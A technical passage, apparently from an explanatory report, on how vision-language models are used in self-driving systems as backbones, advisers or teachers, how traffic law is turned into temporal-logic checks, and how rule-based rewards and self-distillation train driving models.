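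*ETA* (2025) tries to remove the delay by having the large model work ahead. The large model predicts features for the coming moments from earlier images, and a small model adjusts these predictions using the current image. This works for a lorry that has been in view for several seconds, but the large model can't help with a child who was behind a parked van when it started.

The language model's advice should normally expire, but different messages need different time limits. A warning about a cyclist is useless after a few seconds. An officer's order to stop still applies when a truck hides the officer, as happened in the collision that led to Waymo's hand-signal recall. A planner that dropped the order after two seconds could roll forward as the Waymo vehicle did.

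The planner also has to work without advice when the VLM's chip has failed or the VLM is still busy. DriveVLM-Dual's planner can run without the VLM's trajectory. A planner that always received advice in training may do badly without it, so it is worth removing the advice at random during training and testing the planner without advice.

Some systems deliberately call the VLM only for some scenes. In *FASIONAD++* (2025), an estimate of the fast model's uncertainty determines when to activate the slow one. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) similarly uses a fast vision network that scores its own trajectory and calls the VLM only if the score falls below a threshold. This saves computation, but it relies on the fast network to detect difficult scenes. The network might give an excellent score to a trajectory along an open lane beside a burning car, and it would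 then not call the VLM, even though the VLM has the relevant knowledge about fires.

Contradictions between the VLM and the sensors are harder to handle. The planner should rely on the sensors for where things are and let the VLM add restrictions but not remove them. If the VLM reports a clear road and lidar detects an object ahead, the planner should brake, because lidar measures distance directly and VLMs are poor at it. This rule is better than always following the sensors, which would make the planner ignore the warning about the burning vehicle because the sensors would correctly report free space.

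A worker waving cars through a red light also breaks this rule, because the useful advice there is to go. A cautious design could accept such advice only if the sensors confirm that crossing traffic has stopped, and then only at low speed. Added restrictions can also be dangerous. A false warning that makes a car brake hard on a motorway can get it hit from behind, so the planner might respond to an unconfirmed warning by slowing gradually.

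In Senna-2, the planner learns from data how far to follow the VLM, with no written rule for settling conflicts between them. When Song and colleagues fixed the VLM's decision for a whole run on an empty road, the planner sped up or slowed down as directed. The same test with a wrong "accelerate" decision behind a stopped car would be far more informative about safety. In another of the original Senna's crashes, the VLM advised accelerating as a car cut in, and the planner did not brake in time.

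### Using a large model only during development

A language model used as a teacher can take minutes to process a scene that a car has to respond to in a tenth of a second. It can also be far too large to run on the vehicle's computer.

The simplest use is finding rare scenes. Tian and colleagues searched Li Auto's driving logs by typing descriptions such as road debris or animals crossing. The search used CLIP, a network that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, which can be compared to find the images that match a phrase. People then removed the wrong matches. Because this method finds only scenes that somebody thinks to describe, the team also looked for recordings in which the driver's speed or direction varied a lot.

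Waymo has a model called the Critic that looks for poor driving in the company's driving logs and can find problems that nobody has listed in advance. Waymo generates a better alternative for each case, tests the change in simulation and adds it to the training data.

A teacher that labels recordings has the further advantage of seeing how they end. If a worker's gesture is ambiguous, the next ten seconds may show what it meant. But hindsight can also make labels worse. A teacher that has seen a child run out from behind a van may label the earlier frames "brake", and the student then learns to brake for an ordinary parked van.

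Distillation goes further and trains the student on the teacher's full output. Suppose the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 0.70, "slow down" 0.25 and "proceed" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ the student's. Here D is 0.72, and training lowers it towards zero. The student learns that stopping is best and also that slowing down is a much better second choice than driving on, which a single label would leave out.

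### DiMA

Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, apply distillation to a planner's internal features. Their method, DiMA, starts with an existing camera-based planner and trains it alone for 60 passes through the data. A language model then joins it for 30 more. Both use the same scene encoder, which converts the camera images into tokens for the view from above, the car itself, other road users and the map. The language model's errors can therefore improve the encoder on which the planner depends. Leaving out the weights, the training reduces

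L = L_planner + L_LLM + L_recon + L_future + L_scene + L_distill

- **L_planner** covers the planner's usual errors in perception, prediction and planning.
- **L_LLM** covers the language model's own planning and its answers to questions about the scene.
- **L_recon** is the error in restoring tokens of the view from above, after the software has hidden 20 to 40% of them.
- **L_future** is the error in predicting what those tokens will be at later moments.
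- **L_scene** comes from edited scenes. The software adds or removes a car or truck, and the language model has to plan a path that avoids a collision in the new scene.
- **L_distill** penalises differences between the planner's internal features and the language model's.

In the car, the planner can run without the language model, which cuts the time per plan from 286 milliseconds to 59.5. At 100 km/h, the car travels 1.7 metres in that time instead of 7.9.

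The table gives average trajectory errors in metres on nuScenes for UniAD, a well-known planner, before and after this training. TOKEN is a rival system that runs a language model while it plans.

| Scenes | UniAD | UniAD with DiMA | TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation scenes | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Three-point turn | 1.43 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Setting off after a stop | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Overtaking | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

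DiMA also cut the collision rate on all validation scenes from 0.40% to 0.06%. These gains are large for a planner that is no slower than before, but they come from an open-loop test. According to *WAM-Diff* (2025), earlier work on the NAVSIM benchmark found hardly any correlation between this kind of trajectory error and closed-loop performance.

It is doubtful how much of the improvement came from world knowledge. On a set of difficult turns, DiMA reduced a smaller planner's error from 1.37 metres to 0.97. With only one of the three extra tasks, the error was 1.22 metres for hidden-token reconstruction, 1.16 for future prediction and 1.09 for scene editing. The first two tasks don't require facts from text, and scene editing mainly teaches where a car can go when another vehicle is in the way. Three-point turns are rare in the recordings, but they don't test knowledge of who may direct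 traffic. Repeating the experiment with a randomly initialised language model would show how much the original model's earlier training on text contributed.

### How a teacher's mistakes reach the student

Another language model, Llama 3 70B, writes DiMA's questions and answers without access to the images. It works from short descriptions that software generates from each scene's measurements. The examples Hegde and colleagues print include mistakes. One description has a stationary truck moving "towards from" the car. One of Llama's answers is that no action by the car could cause a collision with a bicycle standing behind it to the right, although reversing towards the bicycle could.

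The trained model made a similar mistake. When asked what action could lead to a collision with a specific object in front, it answered "None", but the correct answer was a moderate right turn. We can't tell from one example whether the training answers caused this error, but it is the kind we would expect them to cause.

Random mistakes in a teacher's labels partly cancel out over many examples, but the student can learn consistent mistakes as a rule. If a teacher labels everyone in an orange jacket as a flagger, the student will learn to obey passers-by in orange jackets. That behaviour will count as correct on any test whose answers come from the same teacher, so the test answers have to come from people or another independent source.

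An audit can catch such mistakes if it targets the kinds of scenes where they are likely. Suppose a teacher labels a million scenes, 500 of them with flaggers, and gets half of those 500 wrong. This adds only 0.025 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random check of 2,000 labels would include about one flagger scene. If the auditors check 200 flagger scenes, they will find about 100 mistakes and can relabel the whole category. They should write down their own answer before they see the teacher's, because they may otherwise accept a wrong label that comes with a plausible explanation.

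Tian and colleagues had three people verify every label in their dataset, which is thorough but too expensive for millions of scenes. A second model can do a first check if it is likely to make different mistakes. Waymo introduced its Critic so that its driving model would not evaluate its own output, but the Critic is only partly independent because Waymo built both on the same foundation model. A gap in the foundation model's knowledge could affect both.

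### Choosing between the arrangements

The best argument for using the VLM as the backbone is that the network can plan the path using everything it has detected about a worker's arm, eyes and position, rather than a limited message from a separate model. Training can also improve the whole system at once. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems that they say can reason like a person. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies, but it was also defending its own design against competitors.

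Supporters of the adviser design can point out that the car still drives when the VLM is slow or broken. Engineers can test the planner alone, record each piece of advice, and replay the situation with different advice. The car can also consult the VLM when it meets a scene that nobody recorded.

A teacher adds no delay while the car is driving. It can be the largest model available, and people can correct its labels before the student is trained on them. But the student can't use the teacher on the road. If the recordings contained no burning vehicles, the student had little chance to learn about them through distillation, however much knowledge the teacher had.

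Developers can also combine the arrangements. Waymo uses an adviser and also distils its large models into smaller ones for the car.

| | Backbone | Adviser | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The VLM runs for every plan: 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1 on a workstation card | The planner stays fast, but advice may be 0.4 seconds old or more | Only the student runs: 59.5 ms for DiMA's planner |
| Knowledge in unforeseen scenes | Available directly, if it survived fine-tuning | Available, if the VLM runs in time and the message can express it | Limited to what the student learned from the training scenes |
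| Ease of checking | Hard, because knowledge and control share one network | Easier for manoeuvres in words, harder for feature vectors | Labels are easy to inspect, but the student needs its own tests |
| Typical failure | Drives well on ordinary roads after forgetting rare signs | Gives correct advice too late, or wrong advice that the planner follows | Repeats the teacher's consistent mistakes |

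## Turning traffic law into requirements a machine can check

A language model can also translate traffic law into formal checks on a planned or recorded trajectory. Such a check always gives the same answer for the same trajectory, and a person can read it, unlike a rule that a network learned in training. But someone has to decide everything that the statute leaves unspecified.

### From a statute to a check

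For a stop sign, the work goes as follows:

1. Find the provision. In Germany a stop sign is sign 206, and a driver who meets one must stop and give way.
2. List its conditions as predicates, meaning statements about the scene that are true or false at each moment, such as "a stop sign applies to this lane".
3. State the duty, including the order of events. The car has to stop before it crosses the line.
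4. Set the thresholds, such as the speed below which the car counts as stopped.
5. Run the check on recorded scenes and compare its verdicts with those of a person who knows the law.

Statutes alone are rarely precise enough to turn into requirements a machine can check. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, also relies on court decisions and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, adds legal commentaries and feedback from lawyers, but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, blocked views and signs given by police officers. The collision that led to Waymo's hand-signal recall involved both an officer and a blocked view.

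### A stop sign in temporal logic

Ordinary logic combines statements about a single moment, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). It has no way to express that the car stopped before it crossed the line. Temporal logic adds operators for time:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| X p | p is true at the next moment |
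| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true |
| O p | p is true now or was true at some earlier moment |
| H p | p is true now and was true at every earlier moment |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. For example, H[0,1] p means p has been true throughout the last second.

The stop rule needs five predicates. The numbers in them are illustrative.

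- **sign**: a stop sign applies to the car's lane.
- **cross**: the stop line is in front of the car now but not at the next moment, a definition that Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, also use.
- **near**: the front bumper is no more than 2 metres short of the line.
- **still**: the car's speed is at most 0.1 metres per second.
- **clear**: no vehicle with priority will reach the junction in the next 5 seconds.

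The rule is then

G((sign ∧ cross) → (O H[0,1](near ∧ still) ∧ clear))

Whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must already have stood still close to the line for a full second, and the junction must be clear.

A simpler formula, G(sign → (¬cross U still)), is too strict. It seems to require only that the car stop before crossing, but G applies that requirement afresh at every moment, including after the car has stopped and started to move again. A driver who stops half a metre short of the line and then drives on would have to stop a second time, so the check would report most lawful drivers for a violation.

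The table shows two recordings of cars approaching an empty junction. A negative distance means that the front bumper is past the line.

| Time (s) | Car A: distance (m) | Car A: speed (m/s) | Car B: distance (m) | Car B: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.05 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
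| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | −0.20 | 2.0 | −1.10 | 2.0 |

Car A stands still from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and crosses the line at about 3.4 seconds, so it passes. Car B fails because it slows to 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace, and rolls over the line just after 2.5 seconds without stopping.

The law doesn't specify the three numbers in the predicates or the one-second stop in the formula. Car B would pass if engineers raised the speed for "still" to 0.7 metres per second, perhaps to allow for noisy measurements, and car A would fail if they required a stop of three seconds. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also has to stop for one second, but its designers chose that figure. The 5 seconds in "clear" are also a choice, because German law allows the waiting driver to go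 only if this neither endangers nor substantially hinders traffic with priority, and it doesn't define "substantially" in seconds.

The word "priority" also needs a precise definition. Maierhofer and colleagues give each sign a number for each direction of travel, for example 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign and 3 for a road with no sign, and the vehicle with the higher number goes first. These numbers don't determine who goes first at an all-way stop, where every approach has the same sign. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) formalises the extra rules for that case. Cars already there go first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right does.

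Software can convert a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states that reads a recording one moment at a time. For the stop rule, the main states are "not yet stopped", "stopped" and "violated". The same automaton can run in a vehicle as a monitor. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that some temporal logics also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule. For example, Car B's lowest speed was 0.5 metres per second too high, and that number is more useful in a training reward than just "failed".

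A recording with no stop sign in it also satisfies the formula, because the condition never becomes true. A high pass rate over ordinary driving logs can therefore mean only that the condition rarely occurred. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes this problem for a rule about school buses. The Argoverse 2 dataset contains some school buses, but none of them stops and extends its stop sign, so the researchers had to collect dashcam videos from the web. Simulation can also supply the missing scenes. In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) extract the condition from the formula and generate simulations that are likely to meet it in many different ways. By their most detailed measure, this covered more than twice as many of those ways as the best alternative.

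### Finding the provisions that apply

Even the first step is difficult with a whole traffic code instead of one rule. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one kind of scene. They drew up a tree of 227 scenario categories, such as "T-intersection", and labelled each provision by hand with the categories it requires.

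They then asked Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, whether each category belonged to each provision. Recall is the share of the correct categories that the model found, precision is the share of its chosen categories that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model unaided | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
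| Looking up definitions of the categories | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The new method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a short, 20-token prompt for each category. Jian and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative. The 29.1% improvement they claim is the difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is 57%.

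The software applies a provision only if the scene has every category on the provision's list, so a wrongly added category makes the car miss a rule that applies. The unaided model often added "intersection" to provisions that only mention traffic lights, so a car at a traffic light away from any intersection would not receive those rules. The model's precision was 0.193, meaning that about four in five of the categories it chose were wrong, and few provisions with lists like that would ever apply.

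A missing category makes a provision apply too widely. If the reduced speed for roadworks loses the category "work zone", the car will slow down on ordinary roads as well. The fine-tuned model missed about 60% of the categories, so its provisions would apply in far too many places. (Mistakes in labelling the scene have the reverse effect, because an extra category brings in irrelevant rules and a missing one leaves out rules that apply.) Even with the new method, about a quarter of the chosen categories were wrong, and one wrong category is enough to stop a provision from applying where it should.

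Jian and colleagues next had the model write out what a car must and must not do in each scene. They divided 5,897 recorded scenarios into 104,608 short segments, which fell into 896 different combinations of categories. On these, their method scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. The reported gains of 36.9% and 38.2% are again percentage points.

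These scores measure how similar the model's text is to a text written by people, mainly by counting shared words, so a high score does not show that a requirement is legally correct. Suppose the right answer is "keep 50 metres from the vehicle ahead" and the model writes "keep 5 metres from the vehicle ahead". Six of the seven words match, which gives a score of 0.86. Counting pairs of neighbouring words gives 0.67. Both are above the method's averages for duties, 0.733 and 0.592, although a car that kept only 5 metres away could hardly avoid a crash if the vehicle in front braked. A better test would have lawyers judge each requirement, or run the requirements as checks on recordings with known violations.

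The unaided model scored only 0.234 for duties, yet it did well on ordinary driving-licence questions. Apparently it had learned many rules but couldn't identify which ones applied to a particular scene.

The team also tested a monitor at a national competition in China, with 20 self-driving systems from research institutions and 15 scenarios. The cars drove on real roads, and software added virtual traffic around them. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe normal driving. The monitor also received the exact paths of the virtual vehicles, whereas in ordinary traffic it would have to rely on sensors that sometimes miss things.

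### How often language models mistranslate a rule

Manas and colleagues tested an early version of the idea on 50 rules, taken mainly from German law and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 73% of them correctly into MTL when it worked step by step and 44% when it didn't. The most common mistakes were in the logical connectives. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", meaning at either. Translating this as a logical "and" produces a formula that never applies, because no place is both.

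Newer models still make such mistakes. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. With examples of earlier translations to copy from, the model got 12 rules right, or 11 when people had first rewritten them in simplified English. It got 15 right when the prompt made it identify who does what, describe the scene and then write the rule. With twenty rules, a difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, and the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions that never end.

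The most thorough attempt uses the driving code of Virginia, whose sections average 273 words. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model set-ups each translate 108 sections into a version of LTL for finite recordings. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a set of short robot instructions.

Their method uses software to convert the formulas into automata and find sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models judge each sequence against the text of the law, and the translators revise their formulas. The formulas eventually agreed for 107 sections, but one of the resulting formulas was true of every recording, which left 106 to check.

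Agreement between models doesn't prove that a formula is right, because they can all misread a law in the same way. For each formula, the researchers took one of the shortest sequences it forbids and asked people whether the law also forbids that sequence. People said it did for 89 of the 106 formulas (84%). A formula that fails this check is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong about any of the other sequences.

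One of the published formulas has an error that this check can't catch. Virginia drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. The formula is

G((φ₁ ∧ ¬officer) → F(φ₂ ∧ ((φ₂ U φ₃) ∨ G φ₂)))

Here φ₁ means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, and φ₂ means that the car is standing on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane, clear of any junction. φ₃ means that the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching or that an officer is directing traffic. Saha and colleagues present the formula as an example of what the method does well, and it does handle the officer and the waiting correctly. But F allows the car to pull over at any later moment. A car could block an ambulance for a minute, let it squeeze past, and later stop in the right-hand lane for another reason,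 and under the formula this would count as obeying the law. The human check looked at a sequence that the formula forbids, so it did not test for this one, which the formula wrongly allows.

### Vague words and exceptions

A time limit would fix the ambulance formula, but the statute doesn't give one. Lawmakers often use words like "reasonable" deliberately so that courts can adapt them to circumstances. Zin and colleagues found that the model turned such words into predicates, such as safe_distance, without defining them. The translation is faithful to the law, but it doesn't specify what the car should measure.

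Manas and colleagues replaced vague phrases by hand before the translation started. For example, German law allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The replacement required only a speed below the maximum limit, which is easy to test but omits the requirement to keep control. A car driving just under the limit in thick fog would pass that check and still break the law.

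Engineers can often find a defensible number in court decisions or technical standards. They can also run the check on the same recordings with several values. The exact number matters little if the verdicts hardly change, but if many change, as they did for cars A and B, a lawyer ought to look at the recordings whose verdicts changed. A team could also set two thresholds, one for clearly lawful and one for clearly unlawful behaviour, and have a person judge the cases in between.

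Exact numbers can get lost too. Saha and colleagues had a language model write a list of 352 predicates for the Virginia code, but the list often had no predicate for limits in feet or miles per hour, so the formulas left them out. A section that describes several kinds of aggressive driving also became the single requirement that the car must not drive aggressively.

Exceptions are easier to handle when they are next to the rule. About 30% of the Virginia sections contain the word "except" and 23% the word "unless", and the models usually translated these clauses correctly into extra conditions such as ¬officer. Exceptions in other parts of the code are harder to find. Saha and colleagues gave the models every section that the text cites by number, but this doesn't help when an exception isn't cited that way.

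To handle a worker who waves traffic past a red light, the traffic-light rule needs the exception for flaggers. In Washington State, that exception needs a further rule, because a flagger may not contradict a working signal. Even a complete formula would contain a predicate like "this person has authority to direct traffic", which no sensor can measure directly. One of the German rules allows drivers to cross a solid white line only in exceptional cases but doesn't list them. Two of the three methods that Zin and colleagues compared translated this rule correctly, but the car still can't tell whether it is in an exceptional case.

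### Ranking rules that conflict

Two correct rules can conflict. A car can't keep to a minimum speed and also obey a stop sign, and the only way past a van parked in the lane may be across a line that drivers must not cross. A rulebook handles such conflicts by ranking the rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with an order in which one rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or have no defined relation to it.

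In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a planner chooses between two trajectories by comparing the highest-ranking rule that each one breaks. It picks the trajectory for which that rule ranks lower. If the two rules have the same rank, it picks the trajectory with the smaller violation, and if the violations are equal, it moves down to the next rank. In the paper's example, keeping clear of parked vehicles ranks above staying in lane, so the planner prefers leaving the lane to passing too close to a parked car.

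The order of the rules can have unwanted effects. Suppose the ranking is to avoid collisions, keep clear of parked vehicles, stay in lane and, last, reach the destination. A car that stops behind the parked van breaks only the last rule, so the planner will wait there rather than go round. Moving "reach the destination" above "stay in lane" gets the car past the van, but the car might then cross the line to save a few seconds behind a slow cyclist. The rules therefore need limits on when they apply as well as a rank. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets the order of whole groups of rules change with the situation, for instance when an emergency vehicle is involved, and offers its own orders only as starting points.

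Some rankings are moral or legal decisions. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), which introduced rulebooks, describes one that ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those that somebody else causes. A manufacturer worried about liability might like that order, but it gives lower priority to avoiding a cyclist who has made a mistake in front of the car.

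Traffic codes often don't rank their own rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a prototype based on the British Highway Code that lets the car choose when two "should" rules conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes looking for conflicts in advance by running the automata for different rules together to find situations in which a car can't obey all the rules.

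### Approving and updating the rules

In the Virginia check, 16% of the formulas were wrong. At that rate, a code of 310 provisions would have about 50 wrong formulas, and nobody would know which ones. Each error would affect every car in the fleet, because they all run the same check. So each rule needs approval from a person, and usually from two. A lawyer can judge whether the formula agrees with the way courts apply the law, whether a threshold is defensible and which of two conflicting rules should win. An engineer has to judge whether the vehicle can measure every predicate and how often it will get one wrong. For example, the stop-sign formula may be correct and still allow a dangerous crossing if the vehicle evaluates "clear" as true because a parked lorry hides another car.

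The lawyer can approve a formula without reading temporal logic. Saha and colleagues found that people took too long to compare a formula directly with a long section of law, so they asked people to judge sequences of events instead. Software could show the lawyer several sequences that the formula forbids and several that it only just allows. The lawyer might then notice that the formula allows a car to pull over after the ambulance has gone.

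Laws also change on particular dates, so the developer needs to store each formula with the clause it came from, the dates on which it applies, its thresholds and the names of the people who approved it. When a legislature amends a clause, software can list every formula that depends on it, including those from other sections that refer to it. A language model can draft the new versions. The developer then runs the old and new formulas on the same stored recordings and gives the lawyer every case in which the verdict changed. If no verdict changed, the recordings may lack the situation the amendment covers, in which case the developer has to find or simulate it before the new rule takes effect.

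## Training a driving model to follow written rules

Engineers can use a formal check during training as well as afterwards, scoring the driving model's attempts so that it learns to avoid violations. Imitation alone doesn't achieve this, because a model trained on drivers who roll through stop signs learns to do the same. Researchers have tried putting written rules into a model's parameters by rewarding actions that pass the checks, and by self-distillation, in which a model with the rules in its prompt teaches a copy of itself whose prompt doesn't include them.

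### Turning the Highway Code into a reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a small VLA on three checks based on the UK Highway Code. The model receives one front-camera image, the car's speed and other readings, and a navigation instruction. It outputs a throttle value from 0 to 1 and a steering value from −1 to 1. It first learned by imitating an automated driving program on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. The team then used reinforcement learning with these checks:

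- The car's speed must not exceed the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- The gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, such as one for a wet road.
- The car must start to slow down for people with priority, such as pedestrians on a zebra crossing or waiting to cross a side road that the car is turning into.

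For each image, the model proposes four slightly different actions. A separate VLM, which the training leaves unchanged, extracts predicates from the image, such as "wet road" or "pedestrian waiting". Logic software called PyReason uses them to work out which rules are active, meaning that they apply to the scene. A simple formula for vehicle motion then projects where each action would take the car over a short time, and the checks score the result. The reward is

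R = (1/n) Σ sᵣ + 0.05·(m/n) − ‖a − a*‖²

where n is the number of active rules, m is the number that the action satisfies, and sᵣ is +1 for a satisfied rule and −1 for a broken one. The last term is the squared difference between the proposed action a and the expert program's action a*.

Suppose all three rules are active because the car is following another vehicle into a side road, in rain, and a pedestrian is waiting to cross. The expert program kept the throttle at 0.5. Action A has a throttle of 0.4 and the expert's steering. It satisfies the speed and distance rules but doesn't slow for the pedestrian, so its rule score is 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.367. Subtracting the squared deviation of 0.01 leaves a reward of 0.357. Action B releases the throttle completely and satisfies all three rules. Its rule score is 1.05 and its squared deviation is 0.25, so its reward is 0.80. B gets the higher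 reward even though it is further from the expert's action, so the reward can correct a bad demonstration.

### Three ways of comparing the four actions

The team compared three algorithms that favour the actions with better rewards within a group. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward from each action's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GDPO does this separately for the rule score and the deviation from the expert, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

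The division matters most when the four actions are almost equally good. If their rewards are 1.05, 1.04, 1.05 and 1.04, GRPO turns the tiny differences into values of +1 and −1, while Dr. GRPO gives 0.005 and −0.005. If three of the actions are like A and one is like B, GRPO gives B a value of 1.73 and Dr. GRPO gives it 0.33. GRPO therefore pushes the model less than twice as hard towards yielding to a pedestrian as towards a trivial change in throttle, while Dr. GRPO pushes it more than 60 times as hard.

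Dagda and colleagues tested the trained models on about 3,600 held-out simulator images. The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% after training with Dr. GRPO, which eliminated about two thirds of the violations. GRPO and GDPO reached 97.3% and 97.4%. These differences are too small to rank the algorithms, because the standard deviation across three training runs was about half a point. The scores for individual rules, which run from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied), differ more.

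| Rule | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

After imitation training, the model failed every priority check but still had an overall pass rate of 92.9%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed these failures. The expert program may partly explain them, since its description mentions reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead but not to people waiting at the kerb.

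The best argument for Dr. GRPO is its perfect priority score. But Dr. GRPO also leaves out a penalty that keeps the other two algorithms close to the imitation model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of dropping this penalty and of not dividing.

Following distance barely improved with any of the algorithms. Dagda and colleagues point out that it depends on what the vehicle ahead does. Comparing actions within a group may also contribute to the problem. If the car is already much too close, no action can restore the gap within a short projection, so all four actions break the rule and get the same rule score. Subtracting the group average then reduces each score to zero, and the model learns nothing from the rule.

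### What the rule experiment leaves open

The team retrained the model several times, leaving one rule out of the reward each time, to find out which rule produced which behaviour. The table shows the resulting violation rates in per cent.

| Rule missing from the reward | Priority | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Road-user priority | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Safe speed | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
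| Following distance | 4.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. That fits the results for following distance, where violations rose only when the team removed the following-distance rule. It doesn't fit the results for road-user priority, where removing either of the other rules did nearly as much harm as removing the priority rule.

One possible reason is that a car can pass all three checks by slowing down. No check penalises driving too slowly, and the reward does not include reaching the destination, so only the comparison with the expert discourages needless braking. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO model braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in only 4%, compared with about 10%. A car also passes the priority check as soon as it begins to slow, so it could pass by slowing slightly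 and still drive over the crossing in front of a pedestrian.

The model also moved closer to the expert's actions during reinforcement learning, with its average throttle error falling from 47% to 19%. The initial error was very poor, since always choosing half throttle would never be wrong by more than 50% of the range. The reward includes the expert's action, so some of the improvement may come from 15 more passes of imitation. A control model trained for the same time without the rule scores would show how much the rules contributed.

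The same VLM and checks produced both the training reward and the test scores. This weakness is clearest when the VLM misses a pedestrian. In the side-road example, the priority rule is then inactive, and both actions satisfy the two remaining rules. Action A, which drives on, now gets 1.05 − 0.01 = 1.04, while B still gets 0.80. The car gets no penalty for ignoring the pedestrian, and training discourages it from slowing down because the expert didn't slow down. If the VLM misses a similar pedestrian in the test, the rule is inactive there too, so the failure isn't counted as a violation.

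False detections can also distort the scores. On roads that the VLM labelled icy, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. But the team describes the weather in its simulated drives as clear or rainy, so the VLM may have labelled wet roads as icy. CARLA records the true weather and the true position of every pedestrian, so rescoring the same actions with those records would be an easy way to find such errors.

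The test was also open-loop, with the model predicting five steps of driving from recorded images. The results are good evidence that a rule-based reward can change a model's actions in the intended direction, even with one consumer graphics card, but much weaker evidence that the car would obey the Highway Code on a road. The team lists closed-loop tests and more rules as future work.

### A model that teaches itself from a handbook

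Self-distillation doesn't need formulas. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can produce one unaided. A copy of the model with extra information in its prompt can therefore teach a copy without that information.

DriveOPD, the method that Ma and colleagues published with GeoDrive-Bench, applies this to traffic rules. The student receives a street scene and a question, and writes an answer. The teacher is the original model with its parameters fixed, and its prompt also contains the traffic handbook for the country in the scene. At each position in the student's answer, both copies of the model assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

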